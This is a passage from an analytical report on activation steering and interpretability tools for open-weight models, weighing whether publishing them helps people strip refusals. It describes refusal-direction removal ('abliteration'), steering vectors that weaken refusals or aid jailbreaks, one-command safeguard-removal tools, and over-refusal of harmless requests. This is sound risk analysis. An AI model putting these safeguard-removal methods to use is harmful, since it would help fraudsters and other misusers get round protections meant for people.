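| 30B Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% | 69.01 |

The large gaps show that a sentence or two can push the behaviour far in either direction. They are wider in models trained further after the base stage, which suggests that much of the effect is ordinary instruction-following. The same training makes a model follow both good and bad instructions.

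Hoscilowicz reports that the larger chat and reasoning models were easier to restrain than the smaller ones. The evidence for the chat models is weak because their percentages correspond to 71 scored answers, so 2.82% is two answers and 4.23% is three. The paper warns against reading much into gaps of a few points.

The experiment does little to establish the dilemma for open weights. It changed only the prompt, which anyone could also do with a closed model through a company's interface, so it cannot show what access to the weights adds. It also had no separate attacker, since one experimenter supplied both instructions and neither had to overcome the other. The gap in the table measures how far the behaviour can move, but the dilemma is about whether builders can move it more easily than attackers can.

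A better test would have a builder install safeguards, then have a separate attacker try to defeat them, once with text alone and once with the weights as well. Comparing the two attempts would show how much the weights help the attacker. Researchers could then weigh that against how well the builder restrained the model.

Hoscilowicz leaves activation steering to future work. The refusal experiments of Skifstad and colleagues support the dilemma more directly, because they changed activations in models that had already learned to refuse. The dilemma is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from experiments like these, not from Hoscilowicz's own results.

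It is also harder to establish whether a change is "authorised" when a model's weights are open. A company that runs a closed model can check who is asking for a change. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the software runs on that person's computer and cannot reliably distinguish a builder from an attacker. Permission then comes from a licence or the law, and people may disagree about who has it.

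### Three hard cases

A model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process because the question contains the word "kill". Correcting this should make the model more useful, but it could also weaken refusals that prevent harm, because both kinds of refusal may have the same internal cause. A shared cause would fit the finding of Li and colleagues and of *Steering Externalities* that vectors made for harmless purposes can help jailbreaks succeed.

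*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* presents a method that learns which part of a steering vector harms safety and removes it, while trying to keep the intended effect. The method addresses the safety damage that remained when Li and colleagues removed a refusal direction they had calculated beforehand. It is dual use because it has to find a safety-degrading direction before removing it.

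Developers need to measure both how often a model complies with harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones, as an experiment on training data in *Qwen-Scope* shows. Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned on general instructions and 8,000 safety examples, complied with 22% of harmful test prompts and refused 34.5% of harmless ones. Replacing half of the safety examples with synthetic ones written to activate safety-related SAE features raised compliance with harmful prompts slightly, to 24%, and reduced refusals of harmless prompts to 20.5%. The experiment used fine-tuning, but the same two measurements apply to steering. A change that reduces refusals mainly of harmless requests is largely a repair, but it weakens the safeguard if refusals of harmful requests fall about as much, whatever the developer intended.

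Suppose a model refuses both to discuss a government's human rights record and to help build a bomb, and a user removes only the first refusal. Whether this weakens a safeguard depends on whether discussing the human rights record counts as harmful help, and no measurement of the model can settle that.

The terms in *Qwen-Scope* show how a developer's views can shape what counts as misuse. They prohibit using the tools to produce harmful information that violates "public order, good morals, and socialist core values", and list pornographic, violent, discriminatory and incendiary content. Many people outside China would accept restrictions on violent content but not "socialist core values" as a standard for political speech. A user and a developer could therefore agree on what an intervention does and still disagree about whether it is misuse.

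If lifting the political refusal also makes the model more willing to help build a bomb, the intervention has weakened a safeguard that both sides recognise. This part of the case can be measured, but the user would have to test the other refusals separately.

Suppressing a model's refusals can help a company test the filter that catches harmful answers before they reach the public. The test requires harmful answers, and a well-trained model produces few of them. The company could suppress the refusals in a closed test, collect the answers and count how many the filter misses. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) studies a related use, in which steering produces examples for systems that detect unsafe content.

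The intervention weakens one safeguard to strengthen another, so calling it simply protective or harmful would describe only part of its effect. Whether it helps or harms depends largely on who can access the weakened model and its answers. The company has to protect the vector and the collected answers, as well as the new model file if it writes the change into the weights.

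## Does publishing the tools make misuse easier?

A company that weakens a model to test its own filter can keep the result private, but once steering software is published, its developer can't choose who uses it or whether they strengthen or weaken a model's refusals. Whether publication leads to more misuse depends on what currently stops people who would misuse the software and what other tools they could use.

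### The barrier argument

The case against publication has five premises:

1. Lack of skill, time or money keeps some people from misusing open-weight models.
2. A public tool reduces the skill, time or money they need.
3. These people have no substitute that is equally easy to use.
4. The altered model gives them real help in doing harm.
5. The tool's value to defenders does not outweigh the added harm.

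If the first three are true, publishing the tool lets more people get past a model's safeguards. This causes more harm only if the altered model is also useful to them. Even then, publishing it could do more good than harm if defenders gain enough from the tool.

How much a new tool adds to misuse depends heavily on how many people can already download an altered model. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse a model but don't know how to alter it, and that 900 of them can download a copy someone else has altered. A new tool can help at most the other 100. If 20 of them can operate it, and the altered model gives a quarter of those 20 useful help, publishing the tool adds five people who can misuse the model. If nobody had shared altered copies, publishing it would add 50 at the same proportions.

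### Marginal risk, for a model and for a library

The marginal risk of a release is how much it adds to the harm people could already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing this risk for open-weight models. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but doesn't by itself show that open models add risk.

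Two of Kapoor and colleagues' examples show how the steps work. Attackers have had free automated tools for finding security holes in software for many years, and defenders use such tools to find and fix the holes first. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged that open models added little risk here, although models have become much better at this work since early 2024. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software already made these images possible, but open image models let people without editing skills produce them, and there were documented victims.

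In both cases, a harmful tool existed before the models. The main difference is that the image models brought in people who could not use the older tool well.

The same steps work for a steering library, except that the baseline is a world in which the model's weights are already public, along with other libraries, fine-tuning software and altered copies of many models. When a developer releases a model, the baseline is a world in which nobody outside the company has its weights.

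| Step | Question about a steering library | Answer for a fraudster whose open-weight model refuses to write scam messages |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would use it, and how? | The fraudster steers the model away from refusing |
| Existing risk | What could this person do without it? | Write the messages by hand, reword the request, fine-tune the model or download an altered copy |
| Existing defences | What already protects the victims? | Email filters, banks' fraud checks and the criminal law |
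| Evidence of marginal risk | How many more people succeed with the library? | No direct measurement; the nearest evidence concerns software that edits weights permanently |
| Ease of new defences | Can defenders adapt? | Partly: a filter can catch a scam message whatever software produced it, but nobody can monitor the fraudster's computer |
| Uncertainty | What would change the answer? | Easier libraries, more capable open models, or a shortage of altered copies |

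So a library can have a small marginal risk even if releasing the weights had a large one. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover unforeseen risks.

The starting point for comparison also moves with every release. If ten publishers each release a tool slightly easier to use than the last, each can truthfully say it added little, although the tenth tool may be far easier to use than the first. An analyst can therefore also compare the latest tool with the situation before the first was released. The framework allows this, since Kapoor and colleagues say the comparison need not be with the status quo.

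### Whether skill and cost hold people back

The barrier argument applies less to well-funded criminal groups, which will probably find a way whatever anyone publishes, than to beginners. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how cybercriminals use models without safeguards, examined three underground forums. Experienced members were giving newcomers detailed instructions and sharing scripts for building their own malicious chatbots. The newcomers evidently lacked some of the skill but could get it from others, so a missing tool is not always much of an obstacle.

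*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story published by WYSU, gives a more direct example. Researchers at the AI security company Alice found an exchange on a cybercrime forum in which one user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a public tool for removing the safeguards. This is one anecdote, and nobody knows whether the first user succeeded.

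Removing a model's protections cost little even before such tools became easy to use. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites a team that used fine-tuning to remove most of the protections of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200, using 2024 technology. In another study, researchers did the same to a version of Llama 2 in about an hour on a consumer graphics card. Both results came from research teams, though, and the figures don't include the effort of learning the methods.

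A steering library saves limited effort because the user still has to design the intervention and check its effects. Software that automated those steps too would lower the barrier to misuse much further, and there is some evidence of what happens when such software becomes available.

### What happened when removal became easier

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI security company 10a Labs, counts models on Hugging Face whose safeguards someone deliberately removed. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026. According to the report, removing safeguards took a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when a free tool reduced the job to a single command. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the company Alice, told NPR that work that once required a senior data scientist now needs only internet access and a laptop costing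 about $400.

People published about 89 newly altered models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of accounts that had produced at least one rose from about 640 to more than 1,055. If the first 640 accounts began producing them over the full 22 months, about 29 new accounts started each month before the tool appeared and about 92 each month afterwards.

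This is the closest thing to a test of whether easier tools lead more people to alter models, and it suggests that they do. But it compares before and after without a control group, and some of the growth probably had other causes. Labels on the models link a little over half of the new ones to the tool, or roughly 180 a month. The other 155 or so a month are also well above the earlier figure of 89, though some may be unlabelled products of the same tool, since 21% of all the altered models carry no sign of how they were made. The count would also miss models that their owners had already deleted, which would make the early months look quieter than they were.

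The count covers people who publish altered models, many of whom may have no harmful purpose. To get closer to actual use, Garcia and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended a model without safeguards. They classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as those for fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

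New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before the one-command tool appeared, and coincided with improvements to a popular service for downloading models and running them on a personal computer. This fits the idea that effort holds people back, but the effort of running an altered model seems to have mattered more than the effort of making one.

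### Ready-made substitutes

Someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse can download one. According to WYSU, Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models whose weights have been edited to remove the ability to refuse, up from about 600 in 2024. Three studies used different, more systematic methods to count models without safeguards.

| Study | How it found the models | What it counted | Can it trace a model to a steering tool? |
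|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | 55 search terms and the complete output of 15 prolific accounts; GPT-5 then sorted 17,727 candidates | 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies | Only indirectly: labels link some to a general interpretability library |
| Sokhansanj | Search for terms such as "uncensored" in names, tags and descriptions, up to 9 September 2025 | 8,608 model repositories, including copies | No |
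| Lin and colleagues | 1,218 known examples and some labelled datasets, from which software inferred the status of related models | 11,598 of 17,104 models | No: it traces a model to its parent models and datasets |

The totals measure different things, so they cannot show a trend. Many of the same models presumably appear in all three. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which can bring in models that still refuse harmful requests. Garcia and colleagues relied on one pass by GPT-5 and did not compare its decisions with human ones. Lin and colleagues checked a random sample of 84 of the models they had identified and confirmed that all lacked safeguards, which suggests an error rate below about 3.5%.

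The count by Lin and colleagues includes models that never had safeguards, such as the base version of Mistral 7B, which has over 19 million downloads. The count is therefore a poor measure of how often people remove safeguards. It is still a reasonable measure of how many substitutes are available.

None of the studies can show how many people misuse steering, because they cover only shared files and someone who steers a model at home may not share any. If that person folded the vector into the weights and uploaded the result, it would look like any other altered model. The closest link to published diagnostic tools is the interpretability library in the study by Garcia and colleagues. People used it to find a direction associated with refusal before editing the weights, so at least one kind of public research software has contributed to the supply of altered models.

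For most people who want a model that answers everything, then, downloading an existing one is easier than using a steering library, which takes some programming. The supply is also hard to cut off. People have repackaged each original model an average of 2.4 times, usually in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. An account that had published 936 copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but Garcia and colleagues report that other copies remain in circulation.

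A suitable altered copy isn't always available. A newly released model may not have one for a while, and some people may want to change a behaviour that nobody else has changed. The people who make altered copies also need a tool to do so. They can use fine-tuning or weight-editing software, so a steering library isn't essential to them, but a better tool could help them work faster or alter more models.

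The barrier argument applies more strongly to producers than to ordinary users, because one skilled person with a good tool can supply thousands of people who never install it.

### IBM's defence

Miehling and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misuse, but in their ethics statement they defend publishing their toolkit partly by saying that "these mechanisms are already being exploited in the wild". They cite no source for this. The thousands of altered models offer some support, since many were made by editing out a refusal direction, but those edits are permanent, unlike the temporary changes made by the toolkit's activation methods.

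Even if the claim is true, the fact that some people exploit a mechanism doesn't mean that everyone who wants to can. People had misused photo-editing software for years before image models arrived, yet Kapoor and colleagues found that the models added considerable risk. IBM's defence would also justify releasing the one-command removal tool, since people had been removing safeguards long before it appeared. But the number of altered models being produced rose almost fourfold after the tool's release.

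Miehling and colleagues also write that the toolkit "significantly lowers the barrier" to developing and evaluating steering methods. They mean this as a benefit to researchers, but it would presumably also save some effort for a programmer who wanted to misuse the toolkit.

The reply that easier tools widen the pool of misusers is also incomplete, because a new tool has that effect only if it is easier to use than what is already available. Using IBM's toolkit is harder than downloading an altered copy of a model. IBM's conclusion therefore seems right for most people who would misuse this toolkit, though the reason is that ready-made altered copies already exist. The conclusion is less certain for people who produce altered models, and it wouldn't apply to a much easier tool.

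### What removing refusals costs

An altered copy is a weaker substitute if the alteration has damaged the model. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested whether it changes decisions that have nothing to do with refusal. (The first word of the title is a common name for editing a refusal direction out of a model's weights.)

The July 2026 draft compares two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, with versions altered by a single producer. Each model played the research director of an investment fund, read briefings on a company listed in Warsaw, and predicted whether its share price would rise or fall over the next week. The four models each made five attempts at every prediction for 60 companies over 18 weeks, or 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all.

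Such predictions are close to chance, so a consistent difference between two models more likely reflects inclination than skill. The unaltered models never refused the task, so the edit can't have worked merely by removing refusals.

The altered models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). The edit also raised Qwen's average stated confidence by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered Gemma's by 0.008. Both altered models used fewer words of doubt when they criticised their own decisions.

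Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism in advance, which makes that result more credible than the others. He also discarded and repeated one set of runs after finding that a formatting fault had garbled the altered model's instructions. But the study covers one task in one language, with altered models from one producer. It also tests permanent edits, so it doesn't show that steering has the same effect.

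Removing refusals therefore has side effects, but they would not deter many misusers. The altered models still followed instructions almost as well as the originals, although altered Gemma named a specific event or price that would change its answer 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the original. Someone who wants a scam email loses little if the model also gives more optimistic answers about shares. The side effects matter more to anyone who lets an altered model make decisions, including a security team that uses one for legitimate work and assumes that only the refusals are gone.

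### Does the altered model give real help?

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered models with 19.2%. GPT-5 judged whether each model had complied, and its judgements matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7% of 300 cases. The selection of the 20 altered models favoured large and recent versions from each model family, so they were not a random sample. Sokhansanj's two-page notice on the article, which the journal published in January 2026, is also worth reading for anyone who relies on the exact figures.

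These results show that the alterations work, but a model can comply with a request without giving much help. Sokhansanj counted partial compliance as compliance, and even a fully compliant answer can be wrong. Steered models can also stop refusing and still not comply. The standard method of Skifstad and colleagues suppressed refusals but seldom produced harmful help.

A stricter test is whether people achieve more with a model than without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and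 OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

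The other results slightly favour the group with models. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The models also seemed to help people get started, since for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group completed the step. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

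The companies' safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, were off in this trial, which weakens the common objection that commercial safeguards held the models back. Participants seem to have struggled because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that beginners could not easily recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something by hand.

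The trial gives some reason to doubt that an altered model would have turned a beginner into a capable biologist in mid-2025, but it is weaker evidence about the present. Hong and colleagues warn that their results are not an estimate of the worst case, because both models and users' skills are improving. The trial used the most advanced models of its time, and WYSU cites an estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading ones. Open models have therefore probably caught up with those in the trial and will go on improving.

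The trial also didn't test steering or any other way of removing a trained refusal. Everyone in the group with models had the same access, so the result can't show what a person gains when a model stops refusing. Measuring that would require comparing two groups that use the same model, one with its safeguards and one without.

Biology is also unusually hard for a chatbot to help with because the work depends on practical skill. Much of the work in fraud, by contrast, is writing, so a model's answer may be a convincing scam message that is ready to send. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that he worries less about the information altered models give than about their encouragement, having seen them respond enthusiastically to the idea of building a bomb. A trial that measures completed laboratory tasks would miss this kind of harm.

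It is therefore plausible that publishing the tools gives real help to people who want to cause some harms, but this claim is weakly supported for others. A single answer for all "misuse" would hide that difference, which is why Kapoor and colleagues begin their assessment by naming a specific threat.

### Whether defenders gain more

Miehling and colleagues also argue that their toolkit helps people reduce the risks of steering by helping them understand how far it can change a model and what side effects it has. Some evidence supports this. Researchers outside the large companies discovered that ordinary steering vectors can weaken refusals, so a company that deploys steered models can now test for the problem. Models without refusals also have defensive uses. NPR's interviewees mentioned security research, catching criminals and simulating terrorist attacks for the police.

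Publishers could try to preserve these benefits for defenders without a public release, by giving the tools only to people they had checked. This might work for a few dangerous items, such as a vector that reliably suppresses refusal. It works less well for a general library, because much of its value comes from people the publisher would never have thought to invite. Restricting access would also do little to stop attackers who can write the basic arithmetic themselves, and would deprive defenders of the tests and comparisons that come with a good toolkit.

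Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing models' restrictions, told NPR that a small number of companies decide what models may say, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. This may be a reason to let people change a model's political or moral limits. It is a weaker reason to make help with scams easier to get, but the same tool may do both.

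In software security, Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more than attackers because defenders have better access to the systems they protect. They can scan their own code and repair faults before an attacker finds them. A person who receives a fraudulent message has no such advantage and gains nothing directly from a steering library.

Nobody has measured the benefits and harms of a steering library on the same scale. The evidence on substitutes suggests that an ordinary library adds little harm at present, so even modest benefits to research would probably outweigh it. The balance is much less favourable for software built only to remove refusals, which offers fewer benefits and seems to increase the supply of altered models.

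### An experiment that would settle more of it

No one has measured how many more people succeed at misuse when they have a steering library as well as the alternatives, rather than the alternatives alone. A randomised trial could measure this without exposing anyone to dangerous information.

The researchers would invent a harmless subject, such as a complicated board game. They would train an open-weight model to know the rules and to refuse to discuss them. Participants would have to get the rules from the model and use them to solve game problems. Because the game would exist nowhere else, the researchers would control whether an altered copy of the model was available, which they could not do with a real model and the open internet.

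Everyone would get the model, a computer that could run it and ordinary internet access, including guides to fine-tuning. The researchers would then assign people at random to four groups:

| | No altered copy | Altered copy available to download |
|---|---|---|
| No steering library | Group A | Group C |
| Steering library with its documentation | Group B | Group D |

Half of each group would have no programming experience and half would know some Python. The researchers would record whether each person got past the refusals, how long it took and how many problems they solved. The people marking the solutions would not know which group each one came from.

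If B did better than A but D did no better than C, the library would lower the barrier only where there are no substitutes, which would support IBM's conclusion. If D also did clearly better than C, the reply about a wider pool would be right even with substitutes available. If the library helped people get past the refusals but not solve the problems, the steering might have damaged the answers, and the premise about real help would be in doubt.

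If 20% of people succeed without the library and 30% with it, the trial would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly four times as many as in each group of the biology trial. The researchers should also run a pilot first to estimate the success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the rates they found were much lower, so their trial was too small.

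A parallel trial could estimate the benefits by asking other participants to find and correct a fault planted in a model, some with the same library and some without it. To weigh the two results against each other, someone would still have to decide how much a repaired fault is worth relative to a weakened safeguard.

An invented game also can't show how useful a model is for real crimes, and a trial of individuals would miss the producers who supply everyone else. Those producers' behaviour is easier to study from public records. When a new tool works with some families of models months before others, researchers can count the altered copies of each family before and after the tool's release. If the number jumps only in the supported families, the tool is the likely cause. Garcia and colleagues compared one period with another, so they could not separate the tool's effect from other changes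 in the same months.

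## Licences, gated downloads and hosted access for tools

A developer who releases a tool can still restrict it by forbidding certain uses in a licence, requiring people to log in before they download, keeping the tool on a server, or leaving out the parts that seem most dangerous. Readers can compare these restrictions by asking whom each one stops, whom it records, whom it deters, and how much it hinders honest users. A restriction stops people if it leaves them unable to go ahead, and deters them if they could go ahead but decide not to.

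### Qwen-Scope's terms

At the end of *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen team admits that interpretability research, the study of what happens inside models, does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse. The ban that follows covers the harmful content described earlier and also any use of interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". Violators lose their authorisation automatically and bear all legal liability, and the project owner has the right of final interpretation.

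It is unclear whether this ban is part of the licence. The readme file for the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs repeats the ban under the heading "Caution", but refers to a separate licence file and gives the licence's name only as "qwen". Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), written for an earlier language model, may be that licence. If so, the licence is much looser than the caution. It lets people change and share the material, and use it for any lawful purpose. Alibaba may end the agreement if a user breaches it, and the user must then delete the material. But ignoring a caution in a readme file is not obviously a breach, and a court in Hangzhou would have to decide whether it is.

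The models themselves have permissive terms. Qwen publishes the chat version of Qwen3.5 9B and the base version of Qwen3.5 35B, one of the seven models with Qwen-Scope SAEs, under Apache 2.0. This standard open-source licence allows any use, including commercial use, provided that people who share the material keep certain notices. In a technical report, the Qwen team also urges people not to use its models in ways that violate human ethical values, but this request doesn't change the licence.

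Someone who computes a steering vector directly from one of these models therefore does not have to accept Qwen-Scope's terms. The diagnostic tool has stricter terms than the model, although any harmful answers would come from the model.

### Would ordinary debugging break the ban?

Suppose a company uses Qwen-Scope to stop its customer-service assistant from switching to Chinese. The company's purpose is commercial, and suppressing the Chinese feature interferes with the model's ability to write Chinese. Read literally, the ban covers this use. It would also cover a novelist who amplifies a feature to change the style of a story.

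Both uses closely resemble examples in *Qwen-Scope*. The team presents the stray-Chinese correction as model debugging, and in another example it activates a classical-Chinese feature to give a modern story a classical style. When Alibaba Cloud announced the tools, it promoted them for improving models as well as explaining them, and invited the public to find new uses. "Interfere" therefore probably means something closer to sabotage, and Alibaba is unlikely to object to ordinary debugging. A company's lawyer might still hesitate, because Alibaba decides what the words mean and the authorisation ends automatically.

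The ban does not technically prevent anyone from using the files, which work equally well for someone who ignores it, and it creates no record of who uses them. It may deter companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it is much less likely to deter a fraudster who is already risking prosecution. Most of the burden therefore falls on honest users, who have to work out whether they are allowed to follow the documentation's instructions. The ban does give Alibaba a reason to cite when it asks a website to remove a harmful product built with the SAEs.

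### Permissive and restrictive licences

EasySteer, the fast steering library, is also under Apache 2.0. Its ready-made vectors cover eight areas, including safety, and in an example from Xu and colleagues, a steered model declines to write an erotic story that it would otherwise have begun. The licence lets users weaken refusals as well as strengthen them. It puts almost no burden on honest users, because a company can build the library into a product without asking permission. Using software to commit fraud is still a crime, regardless of the software's licence.

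Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) are more restrictive. They cover the Gemma models before Gemma 4, including the Gemma 3 models that Gemma Scope 2 was built to study.

| | Apache 2.0 | Alibaba Cloud's 2024 agreement | Google's Gemma terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses forbidden | None | Unlawful ones | Unlawful ones and those on a separate list |
| Duty to mark changed files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to bind recipients to limits on use | No | No separate list to pass on | Yes, as an enforceable term |
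| Duty to delete copies if the licence ends | No | Yes | Yes |
| Courts | Not specified | Hangzhou | Santa Clara County, California |

All three licences require people who share changed files to mark them as changed. This should cover someone who folds a steering vector into a model's weights and uploads the result, so leaving the edit unmarked would breach the licence.

The separate list is Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), whose prohibitions include dangerous, illegal and malicious activities. Anyone who passes on a Gemma model or a "Model Derivative" must bind recipients to the same restrictions. Derivatives include "works based on Gemma", but it is unclear whether this covers an SAE or a steering vector (a list of a few thousand numbers) computed from Gemma's activations. If it does, researchers who share either one must attach Google's terms.

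Google also reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise". This could work when another company hosts the model and cooperates, but probably not when the weights are on a private computer, where they run without a connection to Google.

Google switched to the Apache 2.0 licence in April 2026, when it announced its most capable open models in *Gemma 4* (2026). The company wrote that developers could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service", a fairly direct acknowledgement that the old terms burdened honest users. Google's strongest open models now have fewer restrictions than its older, weaker ones. The new licence allows anyone to publish a copy of Gemma 4 without its refusals, as long as they mark the changes and keep the notices. The announcement doesn't discuss misuse. Google may have decided that the old restrictions achieved little,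 or it may have wanted to match competitors such as Qwen.

A restrictive licence is most useful against people who share altered models publicly, because the publisher can find their uploads, many of which are clearly labelled, and ask the hosting site to take them down. The publisher has no comparable way to find someone who alters a model and never shares it.

### Gated downloads

Some publishers gate their downloads. On Hugging Face, a publisher can require visitors to log in, accept terms and share their contact details. The site then either allows the download immediately or waits for the publisher to approve the request.

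Anyone who requests access to *Experimental Checkpoints*, a set of intermediate versions of Qwen3 8B from fine-tuning experiments, accepts all liability for running the models. The developers warn that they have not trained or evaluated the models for safety, and they allow only isolated research.

A gated download that approves every request automatically records access without limiting it. The publisher can see which accounts downloaded the file, which could help a later investigation, and can contact users if the file turns out to be faulty. But the record identifies an account rather than a person, and someone planning a crime can register with a disposable email address. The login may deter casual users who don't want to leave a name, but they could as easily be shy students as people intending misuse.

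Manual approval limits access if the reviewer checks who is asking and why. It takes staff time, so it suits specialised files better than popular models. The Qwen page on Hugging Face lists 553 and 963 beside two sets of Qwen-Scope SAEs, and 837,000 beside a large Qwen3.5 model. These appear to be recent downloads, which Hugging Face usually counts over a month. If every download required a ten-minute review, 963 downloads would occupy about one full-time reviewer for a month, and 837,000 would occupy about 870. There would be fewer applicants than downloads, because one person or program often downloads a file several times, but the large model would still require far more review time.

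A reviewer also has to decide what counts as a good reason for access. An email address from a well-known university is easy to verify, but an independent programmer with a faulty model may have nothing to show except a description of the fault. If the reviewer accepts such descriptions to avoid turning the programmer away, anyone who can write a plausible one will get in.

A gate on one website doesn't restrict access to copies on another. GitCode, a separate code-sharing site, has copies of the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs for Qwen3.5 27B, among others, and they would stay ungated if Alibaba gated the original files. The gate would mainly inconvenience people who use the official source through other software. For example, users can load the same SAEs layer by layer from Decode Research's catalogue page, *qwen3.5-27b*, but with a gate they would first need an approved account.

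### Steering a model on someone else's server

With hosted access, the model runs on a server that belongs to somebody else, and users work with it through a web page or a program. Hosts differ in how much they let people do:

- Neuronpedia is a public website for exploring SAE features. Visitors can browse features from *Qwen-Scope* there, but they can't run new text through the model to search for features unless the Neuronpedia team enables this on request. The site doesn't give a reason, and the cost of computing is as likely an explanation as safety.
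- Alibaba's own demonstration goes further. Qwen describes it as a way to explore and steer the features of Qwen3 models using interactive heatmaps.
- The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research project, lets researchers write their own experiments and send them to shared servers that hold large open-weight models. They can read and change activations without owning the hardware.

Hosted access mainly benefits people who could not otherwise run the model. The largest open models need far more GPUs than most students or small laboratories have, and a hosted service can let them test a hypothesis about such a model in an afternoon.

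Hosting also gives the most control of any of these restrictions, because the host can monitor and refuse requests, as a company with a closed model can. The host loses this control if users can run the model elsewhere. Xu and colleagues built EasySteer to fetch SAE features from Neuronpedia automatically and apply them on the user's own machine. A feature's direction is a list of numbers, so a host that publishes it can't control what people do with it.

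A host that wants to prevent harmful steering could offer only a menu of approved features. This is easy to police but rules out most original research. If users can submit their own vectors, the host can't tell from a vector's name what it does. The host could reject vectors that point away from refusal, but Li and colleagues found that removing the overlap with the refusal direction left most of the effect on jailbreaks in place, so this check would probably miss many harmful vectors. Screening the model's answers would be more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how the user produced them.

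Screening makes some safety research harder. Li and colleagues had to count harmful answers, and a host that blocked them would make such an experiment difficult unless it still reported how many it had blocked. The host could exempt approved researchers, but it would then need the same kind of manual review as a gated download.

Hosted access also gives honest users less privacy and independence. The host can see their unpublished ideas, and a hospital that wants to diagnose a fault in its AI assistant may not be allowed to send patients' messages to an outside server. If the host withdraws a model, other researchers can't repeat experiments on it there, whereas a downloaded copy stays as it was.

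For a small open-weight model, hosting stops very few determined misusers, because they can run the model on their own computers. Hosting protects much more when the weights are closed. A company could let customers steer its model through a limited interface, and a customer who lost access would have no copy of the model.

### Withholding particular vectors or labels

A publisher can also easily describe a method in full but withhold some of its products, such as a vector that suppresses refusals or the labels on sensitive features. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) comes from a project that trained one SAE on the base model and another on a version fine-tuned to have a particular personality, but the company released only the first. It doesn't say why, and the reason may have nothing to do with safety.

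How much protection comes from leaving an item out of a release depends on how easily an outsider can recreate it. A steering vector is usually the easiest, since computing one takes only minutes for a small model. Suitable examples take longer to collect, but many datasets of harmful and harmless requests are public.

Labels are easy to replace. If a publisher removes the label "refusal" from a feature, someone can find the feature again with either method in *Qwen-Scope*, contrasting examples or automatic descriptions. The missing label mostly affects people who browse the dictionary without a particular target, including auditors looking for something unexpected.

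SAEs take more work, though not as much as their size suggests. Kroonen AI trained an SAE with 16,384 features on about 50 million tokens, which took about four hours on a single consumer graphics card. It reads the output of one feed-forward block. Qwen-Scope's SAEs for the same model have four times as many features, cover all 32 layers and were trained on ten times as much text. At Kroonen AI's pace, that much text would take about 40 hours per layer, and the extra features would add to that. The result shows that an SAE can be trained on consumer hardware, but the company doesn't report whether its features can steer the model, so it's unclear whether its SAE is as good as Qwen-Scope's.

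*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* provides SAEs for all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model, each trained on 110 million tokens of computer code. They leave between 6% and 23% of the variation in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer. The maker chose code to get features that would help a smaller model speed up code generation, so the SAEs are probably less useful for studying toxicity or stray Chinese. But they show that someone outside Alibaba can produce a full set for a fairly large model.

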